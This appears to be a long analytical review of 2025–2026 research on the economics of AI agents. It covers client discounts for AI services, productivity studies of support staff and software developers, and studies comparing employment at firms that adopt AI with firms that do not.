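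The scores for single occupations are rough because each occupation received only about 25 ratings. The survey asked what respondents would support for society, but not what they would buy, how much they would pay, or how they felt about automation of their own jobs. Riley warns in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (SUFE Academic Newsletter, 2026) that people may be less comfortable once automation happens.

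The same article reports that 94% of respondents favoured using current AI to assist workers. This fits the bank experiment and the surveys of wealth management clients, in which people objected much less to AI when a person stayed involved.

### How large the AI discount is

None of these experiments measured the AI discount for a real professional service at a real fee. The closest were the story and game experiments, in which the AI label changed what people would pay by about 1 or 2%. Those results are evidence against a very large discount on products that people can judge for themselves. But both had a margin of error above 10% of the price, and a discount of about 16% would eliminate the firm's saving in the running example.

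An average discount also hides how clients behave. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about paying for AI agents, found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to pay something for an agent. Among those who would pay, trust had no clear effect on the amount. If clients of professional firms are similar, most will pay the usual price and a few will leave, and leaving is less costly to the firm than it sounds:

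| How clients respond to the agent | Profit per original client |
|---|---|
| A person does every job, for $400 | $160 |
| The agent does every job, and all clients pay $400 | $222 |
| All clients pay 10% less | $182 |
| One client in ten leaves | $200 |
| One client in ten gets a person instead, for $400 | $216 |

The firm could lose 28% of its clients before the agent made it worse off, if it can also cut the staff time those clients needed. A much smaller share of applicants, 5%, refused to talk to an AI. But the NHH research suggests that the clients who leave may be the best ones, and their fees could be much higher than $400. The firm can protect itself at little cost by offering a person to anyone who asks, as long as it keeps enough people to do the work.

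The discount probably disappears or even becomes a premium when the client can see that the AI's work is better, wants an answer immediately, or has something embarrassing to explain. It is probably largest when the client wants sympathy, has been promised special treatment, or faces a risky decision. It should shrink when someone is liable for the AI's errors, as in Erlei's laboratory markets.

These experiments also leave out bargaining. They measure what a service is worth to people who don't know what it cost to produce, whereas KPMG got its lower audit fee by arguing about that cost.

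### What short experiments cannot show about habit

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and participants usually dealt with the AI once, whereas a client may deal with an accountant for twenty years. Repeated use could make people more comfortable with AI, or it could give them more chances to see it fail.

If algorithm aversion begins with a visible error, a single-session experiment will usually not detect it. Suppose an agent makes an obvious mistake in one conversation out of twenty. Only 5% of participants would see a mistake in a single conversation, but 79% of clients would see at least one over thirty conversations. Their reaction would depend on whether they still judge machines more harshly than they judge people, which none of the recent experiments tested. Clients also overlook many errors in credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase, so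 their trust could last longer than it should.

There is a little evidence on whether familiarity with AI changes how people respond to it. Abel and Johnson found that the AI label had much the same effect on people who follow AI news closely as on those who don't, which suggests the lower ratings weren't just a reaction to something new. In the recruitment trial, the share of applicants who chose the AI stayed fairly stable over time, but most were new applicants rather than the same people choosing again.

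The NHH researchers expect customers to accept chatbots more as they get used to them, until convenience outweighs the human touch. They also describe access to a person as a new status symbol, and status symbols become more valuable as fewer people have them. Both could happen, with most clients moving to AI while a minority pays more than today for a person. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same clients for a year or more, with real fees and an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. Companies that have replaced staff are running a rough version of this test, and one of them, Klarna, went back to offering human agents.

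## Productivity where AI has been deployed

### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond made one of the first large measurements of generative AI at work. They studied a big customer support operation that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant helped the staff, who still dealt with customers themselves. Because some staff got it earlier than others, the researchers could compare staff with and without it over the same months, which helps separate its effect from seasonal changes. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), staff with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, and less skilled staff gained more than highly skilled staff.

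US employers spend $36.42 an hour on office staff, so a worker who resolves four issues an hour costs $9.11 per issue. A 14% productivity gain lowers that to $7.99, saving the firm $1.12 per issue before it pays for the AI assistant.

An AI assistant can slow some staff down even when average speed improves. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports results for five groups of support staff in a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Using the AI cut response times by 12–13% in two of the groups but lengthened them by 9% in another. That group's customers were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to contact support again within ten minutes.

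In both studies a person handled every case, so the results measure augmentation and can't show what a firm saves when an AI agent handles cases alone. The relevant figure for that is the resolution rate, the share of cases the agent closes without a person. It can overstate the agent's success because a case also looks closed when the customer gives up.

Suppose a case costs $8 when a person handles it and $1 when the agent tries it, and the agent passes 30% of cases on to staff. The average cost is then $3.40. If half of the customers whose cases the agent closed come back and need a person, the average rises to $6.20. Unless the firm tracks repeat contacts, it will record a 70% resolution rate in both scenarios. The Alibaba researchers counted repeat contacts within ten minutes and between ten minutes and three days, and a firm could do the same. This count would still miss customers who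 gave up and took their business elsewhere.

### Software firms that adopted agents

The most detailed evidence on agents inside firms comes from software development. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August version covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes, task progress and calendar meetings, so the researchers could follow work from the first line of code to the finished product.

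Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. This method, staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take. The assumption could still fail if, for example, a new head of engineering both buys agents and reorganises the teams.

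Chen and Stratton estimated separate effects for agents and for assistants, which suggest code while an engineer works. They revised their paper on 14 November. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new figures, which cover 445 million events at 655 firms up to August 2026.

| Change after adoption | Assistants (August version) | Agents (August version) | Agents (November version) |
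|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, could be chance | +30% | +44% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% | – |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5%, could be chance | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues (tasks finished and in use) | Small, could be chance | Small, could be chance | +13.7%, borderline |

Engineers with agents wrote much more code, but their firms finished only slightly more work. The August data ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues. Chen and Stratton also checked whether the issues had become bigger, which would hide a rise in output. They trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

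The November estimate of 13.7% is higher than the limit in the August version. The newer data cover five more months, during which agents improved, and a somewhat different set of firms. A measured gain from agents can therefore go out of date within months, so the 13.7% may already be too low.

Employment barely changed. For agents, the August version rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff. The estimate for engineers is much less precise, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

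### Where the extra code went

Another engineer normally has to approve a pull request before the code becomes part of the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments. In the November version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the review took 58.5% longer.

Chen and Stratton built a model of software production to explain this. In the model, AI lets engineers produce more code but can also lower its quality, so reviewers have more to read and send back. Firms respond by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that coding labour fell 22.7% and review labour rose 43.4%. If the combined total stayed the same, review's share of it rose from about a third to about half.

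The study measured a case of the checking bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues predicted. They also warned that firms would let unchecked work through, but the study found little sign of this, since the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, a developer who had expected most teams to approve AI-written code without careful review, accepted the correction. He points out, however, that firms that pay to track their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages. An engineer at one firm told the researchers that AI-written code had caused outages there, after which the firm required a senior engineer to approve such code.

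Firms can't easily fix the review bottleneck by hiring. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, which a new employee would need time to learn. AI review tools haven't removed the bottleneck either. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, people still did most of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of one large multinational, found that developers who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the longest queues may have been the most eager to try AI. According to the same study, a few companies, including OpenAI, have built software with little or no human involvement, so human review is partly a choice.

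In Chen and Stratton's model, growth in software output depends heavily on the pace of code review. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These are simulations rather than forecasts, and the field could change a lot in five years. Woodruff worries that such numbers will push managers to approve code faster without understanding it, a problem that approval times alone would not show.

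Slow review may not be the only reason so little of the extra code became finished work. In a comment on an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may use the time they save to test or tidy old code, and that cautious firms give AI mostly low-risk work such as maintenance. Jellyfish sells tools for finding such problems, so it benefits if firms think they have them. Both explanations are plausible, though, and neither would increase the number of resolved issues.

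### From a faster task to a cheaper product

Longer reviews reduce the time saved by faster coding. Suppose a new feature takes ten working days, with four for writing the code, two for review and four for planning, testing and release. If an agent halves the coding time and nothing else changes, the feature takes eight days, a saving of 20%. But if review also takes 56.1% longer, it grows from 2 days to 3.1, and the feature takes 9.1 days, a saving of only 9%.

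That saves time but not necessarily money, because code waiting in a queue costs no wages. The engineer in the earlier example costs $20,000 a month. If the engineer's output rises by 13.7%, the extra work is worth $2,740 a month, so the firm gains only if the AI costs less than that. One coding tool used up to Uber's original limit of $1,500 a month would make each finished task about 5% cheaper, while two tools at the limit would make it about 1% more expensive.

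If a manager judged the agents by lines of code instead, the 44% increase would seem to justify spending up to $8,800 a month, and even a $7,500 bill would look worthwhile. Most firms spend far less than these amounts, so a small gain in output is enough to cover their bills. The risk of overspending is greatest at the few firms with very large bills.

Public software projects show the same pattern with much larger numbers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

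They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and finish it on their own. The estimates below are for developers who used all three:

| Measure | Increase after adopting all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
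| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

The effects are larger than at Jellyfish's firms partly because Demirer and colleagues measured developers who used the tools, while Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, where some engineers hardly use the tools their employer has bought. Developers also choose when to start using AI, perhaps at the beginning of a busy project. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI and checked that the matched developers had followed similar trends beforehand.

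They explain the shrinking gains with a version of the linked-tasks theory, in which each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. If code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

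*Y* = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. The equal weights are illustrative, but a limit exists whatever the weights are, as long as people must do part of the work. Agents can get past it only by taking over the later stages too, and Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to do this.

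The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, with a sharp acceleration on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe software that companies build for their own use, where an agent's work doesn't need a buyer.

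AI companies themselves may be getting much more out of agents. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when an agent writes it. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June that writing code rarely slows the team down anymore, but verification, code review and security now do.

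### METR's trials with experienced developers

Records from firms always leave some doubt about what would have happened without AI. A randomised trial removes that doubt, at least in principle, and METR ran one in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the design. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When it was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

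The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they had believed it was making them 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the models are several generations old, but the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured still matters to anyone who relies on surveys. Scientific American cites a 2025 survey by a Google research team in which more than 80% of nearly 5,000 technology workers said AI had made them more productive.

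In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new ones 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero.

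METR doesn't trust these results, mainly because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

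A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5% on each of 60 tasks and by 70% on each of another 40, and all 100 would take equally long by hand. The average saving is 31%. If developers keep 30 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be about 14%.

A reanalysis of the data by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this explanation. The speedup was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot. However, the reanalysis could not include tasks that developers never submitted.

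The task times were also hard to interpret for other reasons. Developers who ran an agent often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long each task had taken. Some said their finished work differed depending on whether they had AI, for example in code quality or the number of tests they wrote. Some also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks they had to do without it.

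METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially. This conclusion is reasonable, but it relies more on what developers said and did than on the measured times. Their refusal to work without AI for $50 an hour is evidence that they value it, but they may value it partly because it makes the work more pleasant.

METR has considered having each developer work either with or without AI for the whole study, instead of assigning AI task by task. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join if they risked going without AI for the entire study. Giving everyone the same fixed task also prevents developers from choosing which tasks to include, and METR used this design in its later pilot with Claude Fable 5. For firms, the difficulty means that the realistic alternative to an agent working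 alone is now often an employee with an agent, and it is becoming hard to find out what that employee would cost working without AI.

### What executives see in their own firms

Developers are among the heaviest users of AI, so their gains are weak evidence about the average firm. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks to get more executives to answer. Their questions covered AI in general rather than agents, and the most common use was generating text.

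| | Share of firms, or average expected change |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 69% |
| No effect on productivity over the past three years | 89% |
| No effect on employment over the past three years | more than 90% |
| Expected change in productivity over the next three years | +1.4% |
| Expected change in output | +0.8% |
| Expected change in employment | −0.7% |

The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. If none of those firms reported an effect, about 16% of the firms that use AI did. That is still a small share, but the firms were reporting on the previous three years, and capable agents didn't exist for most of that time. In October 2025, a month before the survey began, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had an automation rate of 2.5%.

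Executives may also miss gains that exist. They use AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and their staff may spend some of the time they save on work that doesn't affect sales. The survey defines productivity as sales per employee, which doesn't rise if the gains go to clients as lower fees. If each employee at an accountancy firm serves 10% more clients at fees 9% lower, sales per employee stay almost the same.

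The expected changes are small compared with the savings on single tasks. US executives are the most optimistic and expect productivity to rise by 2.25%. Across the four countries, about half of the expected gain comes from higher output and half from fewer staff. A 0.7% fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to US employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Neither group has a record of successful predictions about AI, and both answered before the large improvements of 2026.

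Job cuts could be holding productivity back. Mark Ma argues this in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), based on an analysis of millions of employee reviews and the finances of US public companies. Firms that announced more AI investment also announced more AI-related job cuts, and firms whose employees wrote more negatively about AI were less productive. Staff who expect to lose their jobs to AI have little reason to show their employer how much time it saves. But cause and effect could also be reversed, because a firm already doing badly is more likely to cut jobs and have unhappy staff.

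## Employment records of firms that adopt AI

If AI lets a firm do the same work with fewer people, the effect should eventually be visible in its payroll. The software firms that Chen and Stratton studied kept nearly all their staff, but they belong to one industry. Findings from broader records conflict. Danish firms that adopted AI early hired fewer people than expected from their past growth, while US firms that spend heavily on AI grew faster than similar firms.

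### Early adopters in Denmark

Denmark has unusually good records on this question. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, dropped AI from its survey of firms' technology use in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking about it, so researchers can tell which firms first used AI in 2023. A separate Danish register records every wage payment by month. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) linked the two for Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank, in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*. The data cover about 4,000 firms with some 800,000 workers, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026).

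Adopters were larger than other firms from the start, so comparing their headcounts directly would be misleading. The researchers used each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 to estimate its trend. They then measured how far its later employment departed from that trend, and compared adopters with firms in the same narrowly defined industry that reported no AI use.

After two years, employment at firms that adopted AI had fallen 6% further behind its expected path than employment at non-adopters, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%. Adopters did not necessarily shrink. A firm that grew from 40 staff to 41 when it had been on course for 46 would be 11% behind.

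The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment ended up about 15% below trend. Employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, although they shifted it out of the occupations most exposed to AI. Across all adopters, employment in exposed occupations fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the drop was sharpest among young graduates.

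Firms reduced their staff by hiring less, not by dismissing people. The number of staff who had joined within the past two years fell about 24% below trend. Normal turnover makes it easy to shrink this way. A firm that loses 15% of its staff every year can become 11% smaller in three years by leaving about one vacancy in four unfilled.

Wages did not change, but Bonin and colleagues note that their method could miss a wage effect, because firms in the same industry compete for the same workers and have to pay them about the same.

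The study found no visible effect on total employment in Denmark. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said this suggests that people the adopters would have hired found jobs elsewhere. The adopters whose employment fell behind also employ few people. If such firms had 5% of a country's workers, a 15% shortfall would be only 0.75% of total employment, spread over three years.

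Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and there are reasons to be cautious. The gap opened in 2023 and then widened at a roughly steady rate. AI could produce that pattern, but so could a wrong forecast. The forecast is based on only two years, when many firms were hiring quickly after the pandemic. If future adopters had expanded unusually fast in those years, they would probably have slowed down more than other firms even without AI. This explanation fits less well with the gap's concentration in exposed occupations, unless the hiring boom was concentrated there too.

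The size of the gap also depends on the method. In the June version, the gap was about 8% after two years, or 14% when the researchers weighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters in size and pay. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them. Some may have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do later.

Another Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records up to December 2024. It found no change in earnings or hours, either for workers who used chatbots or at firms that adopted them, and its estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. Staff did take on new tasks, such as checking AI output and fitting AI into existing systems.

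### US firms that spend on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combines Ramp's payment records with headcounts from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, for 21,559 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter once the firm has paid AI suppliers at least $100 a month for three months in a row. The top third of adopters by spending per employee in those months are heavy spenders, and the rest are light spenders.

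Over the two years after adoption, firms that spent heavily on AI averaged 10.2% more employees than comparable firms. Light spenders averaged 0.6% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The heavy spenders' lead grew from 2% after three months to about 21% after a year and 32% after eighteen months. Their entry-level headcount rose by 12.0%, and they also added staff in customer service, where AI agents might seem most likely to replace people.

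Growing firms are more likely to buy AI. In the year before adoption, the median heavy spender grew by 8.9% and the median light spender by 5.4%, while firms that never adopted AI grew by 1.6%. To account for this, Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with firms that adopted later and went on to spend at a similar rate.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Light spenders appear to have grown by 6.5% when compared with firms that never adopted AI, but not at all when compared with later adopters. For light spenders, the apparent benefit of AI came entirely from existing differences between firms that buy it and firms that don't.

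Heavy spenders on AI still lead in the better comparison, which is with later adopters, but that comparison is less reliable for them. The two groups should have grown in parallel beforehand if later adopters are a good guide to what would have happened without AI. Instead, they differed significantly in three of the 11 earlier months that the researchers checked, and chance alone should produce fewer than one such month.

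Comparing adopters with firms that adopt later also doesn't correct for whatever prompted a firm to adopt when it did. A start-up that has just raised money hires people and buys software in the same few months, while firms that adopt later may not have raised money yet. About a third of the adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted.

The amounts of money involved also make it easier to believe that firms about to grow bought AI along with everything else than that AI made them grow. The average heavy spender had 27 staff and spent $34 per employee per month on AI, or about $900 in total. A 32% lead in headcount is eight or nine extra people, who would cost more than $75,000 a month at the average US full-time rate. AI could still have brought in enough business to pay them, and Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, notes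 that spending on AI rose after the first three months.

The best evidence that AI contributed comes from the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies. Heavy spenders there grew by 13.4%, and before they adopted AI, they had grown at a similar rate to firms that adopted it later. AI is also most useful in this kind of work, and a firm that can build more software with it might hire people to sell and support that software. The gain was not statistically significant in any other sector.

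Revelio estimates the headcounts from public online profiles and adjusts for occupations in which fewer people have one. Even so, a firm whose new staff keep their profiles up to date could still appear to grow faster than it did.

Kharazian advises young people to choose a firm that uses AI over an otherwise similar one because the firm using AI is more likely to grow. The advice is reasonable even if AI isn't causing the growth. The claim in the article's title needs much stronger evidence, since start-ups can expand while other firms cut back.

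### Exposure to agents inferred from share prices

Both of those studies cover AI in general. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) tried to study agents separately in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. They couldn't observe which firms use agents, so they inferred each firm's exposure to agents from its share price.

They started with records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's tokens. They counted tokens as agentic if the model ended its reply by requesting a tool. By this measure, agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. For each listed company, Borri and colleagues then estimated an equation over 26 weeks. In simplified form, it is

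weekly share return = *α* + *β* × growth in agentic tokens + *γ* × market return.

The company's exposure is *β*. Suppose agentic tokens grow 36 percentage points faster than usual in one week, which is a typical swing. The shares of a company with a *β* of 0.01 would then rise 0.36% more than the market's movement explains. For this to work, investors need to react to the same developments in the same weeks, but they don't need to see OpenRouter's figures.

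Borri and colleagues compared companies' exposure to AI agents with their later job postings, using 34.8 million postings from 1,784 companies between January 2022 and July 2026. A company one standard deviation above the average, or more exposed than roughly 84% of companies, had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. The average company posts about 2,000 jobs in six months, so a 2.11% reduction is about 42 fewer postings. Exposure to AI in general made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents.

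They also studied the six months after Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code on 29 September 2025. Companies that were one standard deviation more exposed before the release had 4.73% lower growth in postings over that period. Until then, their postings had followed the same trend as other companies'. Postings for senior jobs did not fall significantly, while those for all other jobs fell by about 4.5%. Postings for junior jobs, narrowly defined, fell no more than those for mid-level jobs. Advertised wages did not fall, and neither did postings that asked for experience with AI tools.

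The exposure measure has a modest link to what companies report. A company one standard deviation more exposed was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its official reports over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. Companies can write about agents without using them, so this is only limited evidence that the measure reflects what companies do.

A high *β* also means that a company's shares rise when the use of agents grows. If agents threaten a company's business, it would tend to have a negative *β* and count as one of the least exposed, even if it were cutting staff because of agents. The study therefore compares companies that investors expect agents to help with companies they expect them to hurt.

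The estimates are also noisy. If a company's shares typically move by 5% a week for company-specific reasons, 26 weeks of data give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for their reaction to a typical swing in agent use. The largest average reaction in any industry, in either direction, seems to have been around half a point. Noise alone usually hides a relationship rather than creating one, so it doesn't explain the result. *β* may instead measure how companies react to something else that happened in the same weeks, which would be a more serious problem.

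The results from the Claude Code release are vulnerable to this because they depend on how share prices moved between April and September 2025. Agentic tokens on OpenRouter more than doubled in May and almost halved in June, while share prices were also reacting to changes in US tariffs. Consumer durables, a group that includes cars, had the highest average exposure over the whole study. Borri and colleagues found no clear effect on postings in high technology and telecoms, where agents should matter most. The tariff explanation is only a guess, but the measure can't rule it out.

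The main six-month result covers more periods, but they overlap and start in only about seven different months. Growth in the use of agents running on open models, which anyone can download, also had almost no correlation (0.04) with growth in the use of those running on closed models. If both reflected a general spread of agents through the economy, they should have moved together more. The 2.11% figure is therefore interesting early evidence, but much less secure than its statistical significance suggests. Job advertisements are also an imprecise measure of hiring, since one posting can lead to several hires or none.

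### Young workers in exposed occupations

US payroll records show a larger gap, though only for one age group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm.

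The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026. Using a simpler measure that doesn't adjust for changes at the firm, it finds that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. On the same measure, the gap was about 15% in July 2025, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses.

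The 19% is the gap between these young people's employment and that of their less exposed peers, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment had grown by 10% among those peers, it would have fallen by about 11% among these young people. Most of the gap comes from less hiring. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to assist their own work.

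The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for higher interest rates and remote work, but it narrows when they account for education. Some of the gap began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They describe it as an early indicator, not an estimate of what AI caused.

In Denmark, employment fell in the industries most exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that fall to firms that had adopted it. The rest arose because those industries contain more firms that were shrinking anyway. If the same share applied to the US gap, which nobody has tested, AI adoption would explain less than 5 of the 19 points.

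Unemployment among recent US graduates hasn't jumped either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined national household survey data for June, July and August 2026. The unemployment rate was no higher than in earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either. Graduate employment in exposed occupations can fall without raising unemployment, because a graduate who wanted to write software but now works in a shop isn't unemployed.

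### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to shrink, because AI agents already close many customer cases without a person. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Only the last eight of the 70 quarterly counts since 2009 were lower than a year earlier.

The Philippine outsourcing industry is still adding jobs. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and had revenues of $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), which describes entry-level jobs as the industry's main difficulty. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion, as Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

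These figures don't necessarily conflict. The Philippine total includes IT services and back-office work as well as call centres, and one country can gain jobs while the world loses them. If companies elsewhere cut 100 call centre jobs and move another 50 to Manila, the worldwide count falls by 100 and the Philippine count rises by 50. An American company can also hire customer service workers in Manila for far less than it would pay Americans, so an AI agent has to be cheaper than a worker in Manila to save the company money.

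Job losses don't prove that AI caused them either. Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years and now has about 40,000. Its leaders blame low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026).

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Data up to | Result |
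|---|---|---|---|
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish adopters and non-adopters, each against its own earlier path | Late 2025 | Employment 11% lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | December 2024 | No change in earnings or hours |
| Kharazian and colleagues | US heavy spenders and later heavy spenders | February 2026 | Headcount 10.2% higher |
| Borri and colleagues | US listed companies with more and less exposure to agents | July 2026 | Growth in job postings 2.11% lower |
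| *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* | Young US workers in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | Employment 19% lower |

Much of the conflict between the Danish and Ramp results could come from how each study compares firms. Suppose a firm grew by 20% a year before it adopted AI and by 12% a year afterwards, while a similar firm without AI grew by 5% a year throughout. Comparing the two firms' growth after adoption puts the adopter 7 points ahead, but comparing each firm with its own past puts the adopter 8 points behind. The Danish method subtracts each firm's own trend and Ramp's doesn't, though Ramp's adopters and later adopters are much more alike than the two firms in this example.

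The firms that fell behind in Denmark and those that grew in the United States were both small, so size doesn't explain the difference. What the firms sell may matter more. A venture-backed software company can use cheaper development to enter new markets, so it hires. A Danish engineering office with steady clients may have no more work to sell, so it leaves a vacancy unfilled.

How heavily firms use AI could also explain why the two results differ, but only if light use reduced hiring, and Ramp's light spenders showed no change. The Danish survey records whether a firm uses AI but not how much, so a firm where three people use a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around agents.

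Most of these records also provide little evidence about agents. The Danish firms adopted AI in 2023, mainly to generate text and code with chatbots, and Ramp's data end in February 2026. Only the share-price study separates agents from other AI, but it has the weakest measure of who uses them. The best direct evidence on agents is still Chen and Stratton's study, in which software firms' total staff barely changed.

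Timing explains part of the difference between the two Danish studies. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end a year earlier, when the gap in the central bank's data was about 6% instead of 11%. They also measured earnings and hours, which people who already have a job can keep while their employer stops recruiting. But 6% is still well above the 2% they could rule out at workplaces, so some of the disagreement remains. The forecast paths may explain it.

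Studies based on company accounts may find no effect on employment because their data are too coarse. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms for the Bank for International Settlements and found that AI raised productivity by 4% at European firms and did not reduce employment. A European Central Bank study also found that AI was not yet replacing jobs, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026). When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same Danish firms' annual accounts, the result could have been anything from an 8% fall to a 5% rise. An effect of the size they found in the monthly records would be easy to miss in such data.

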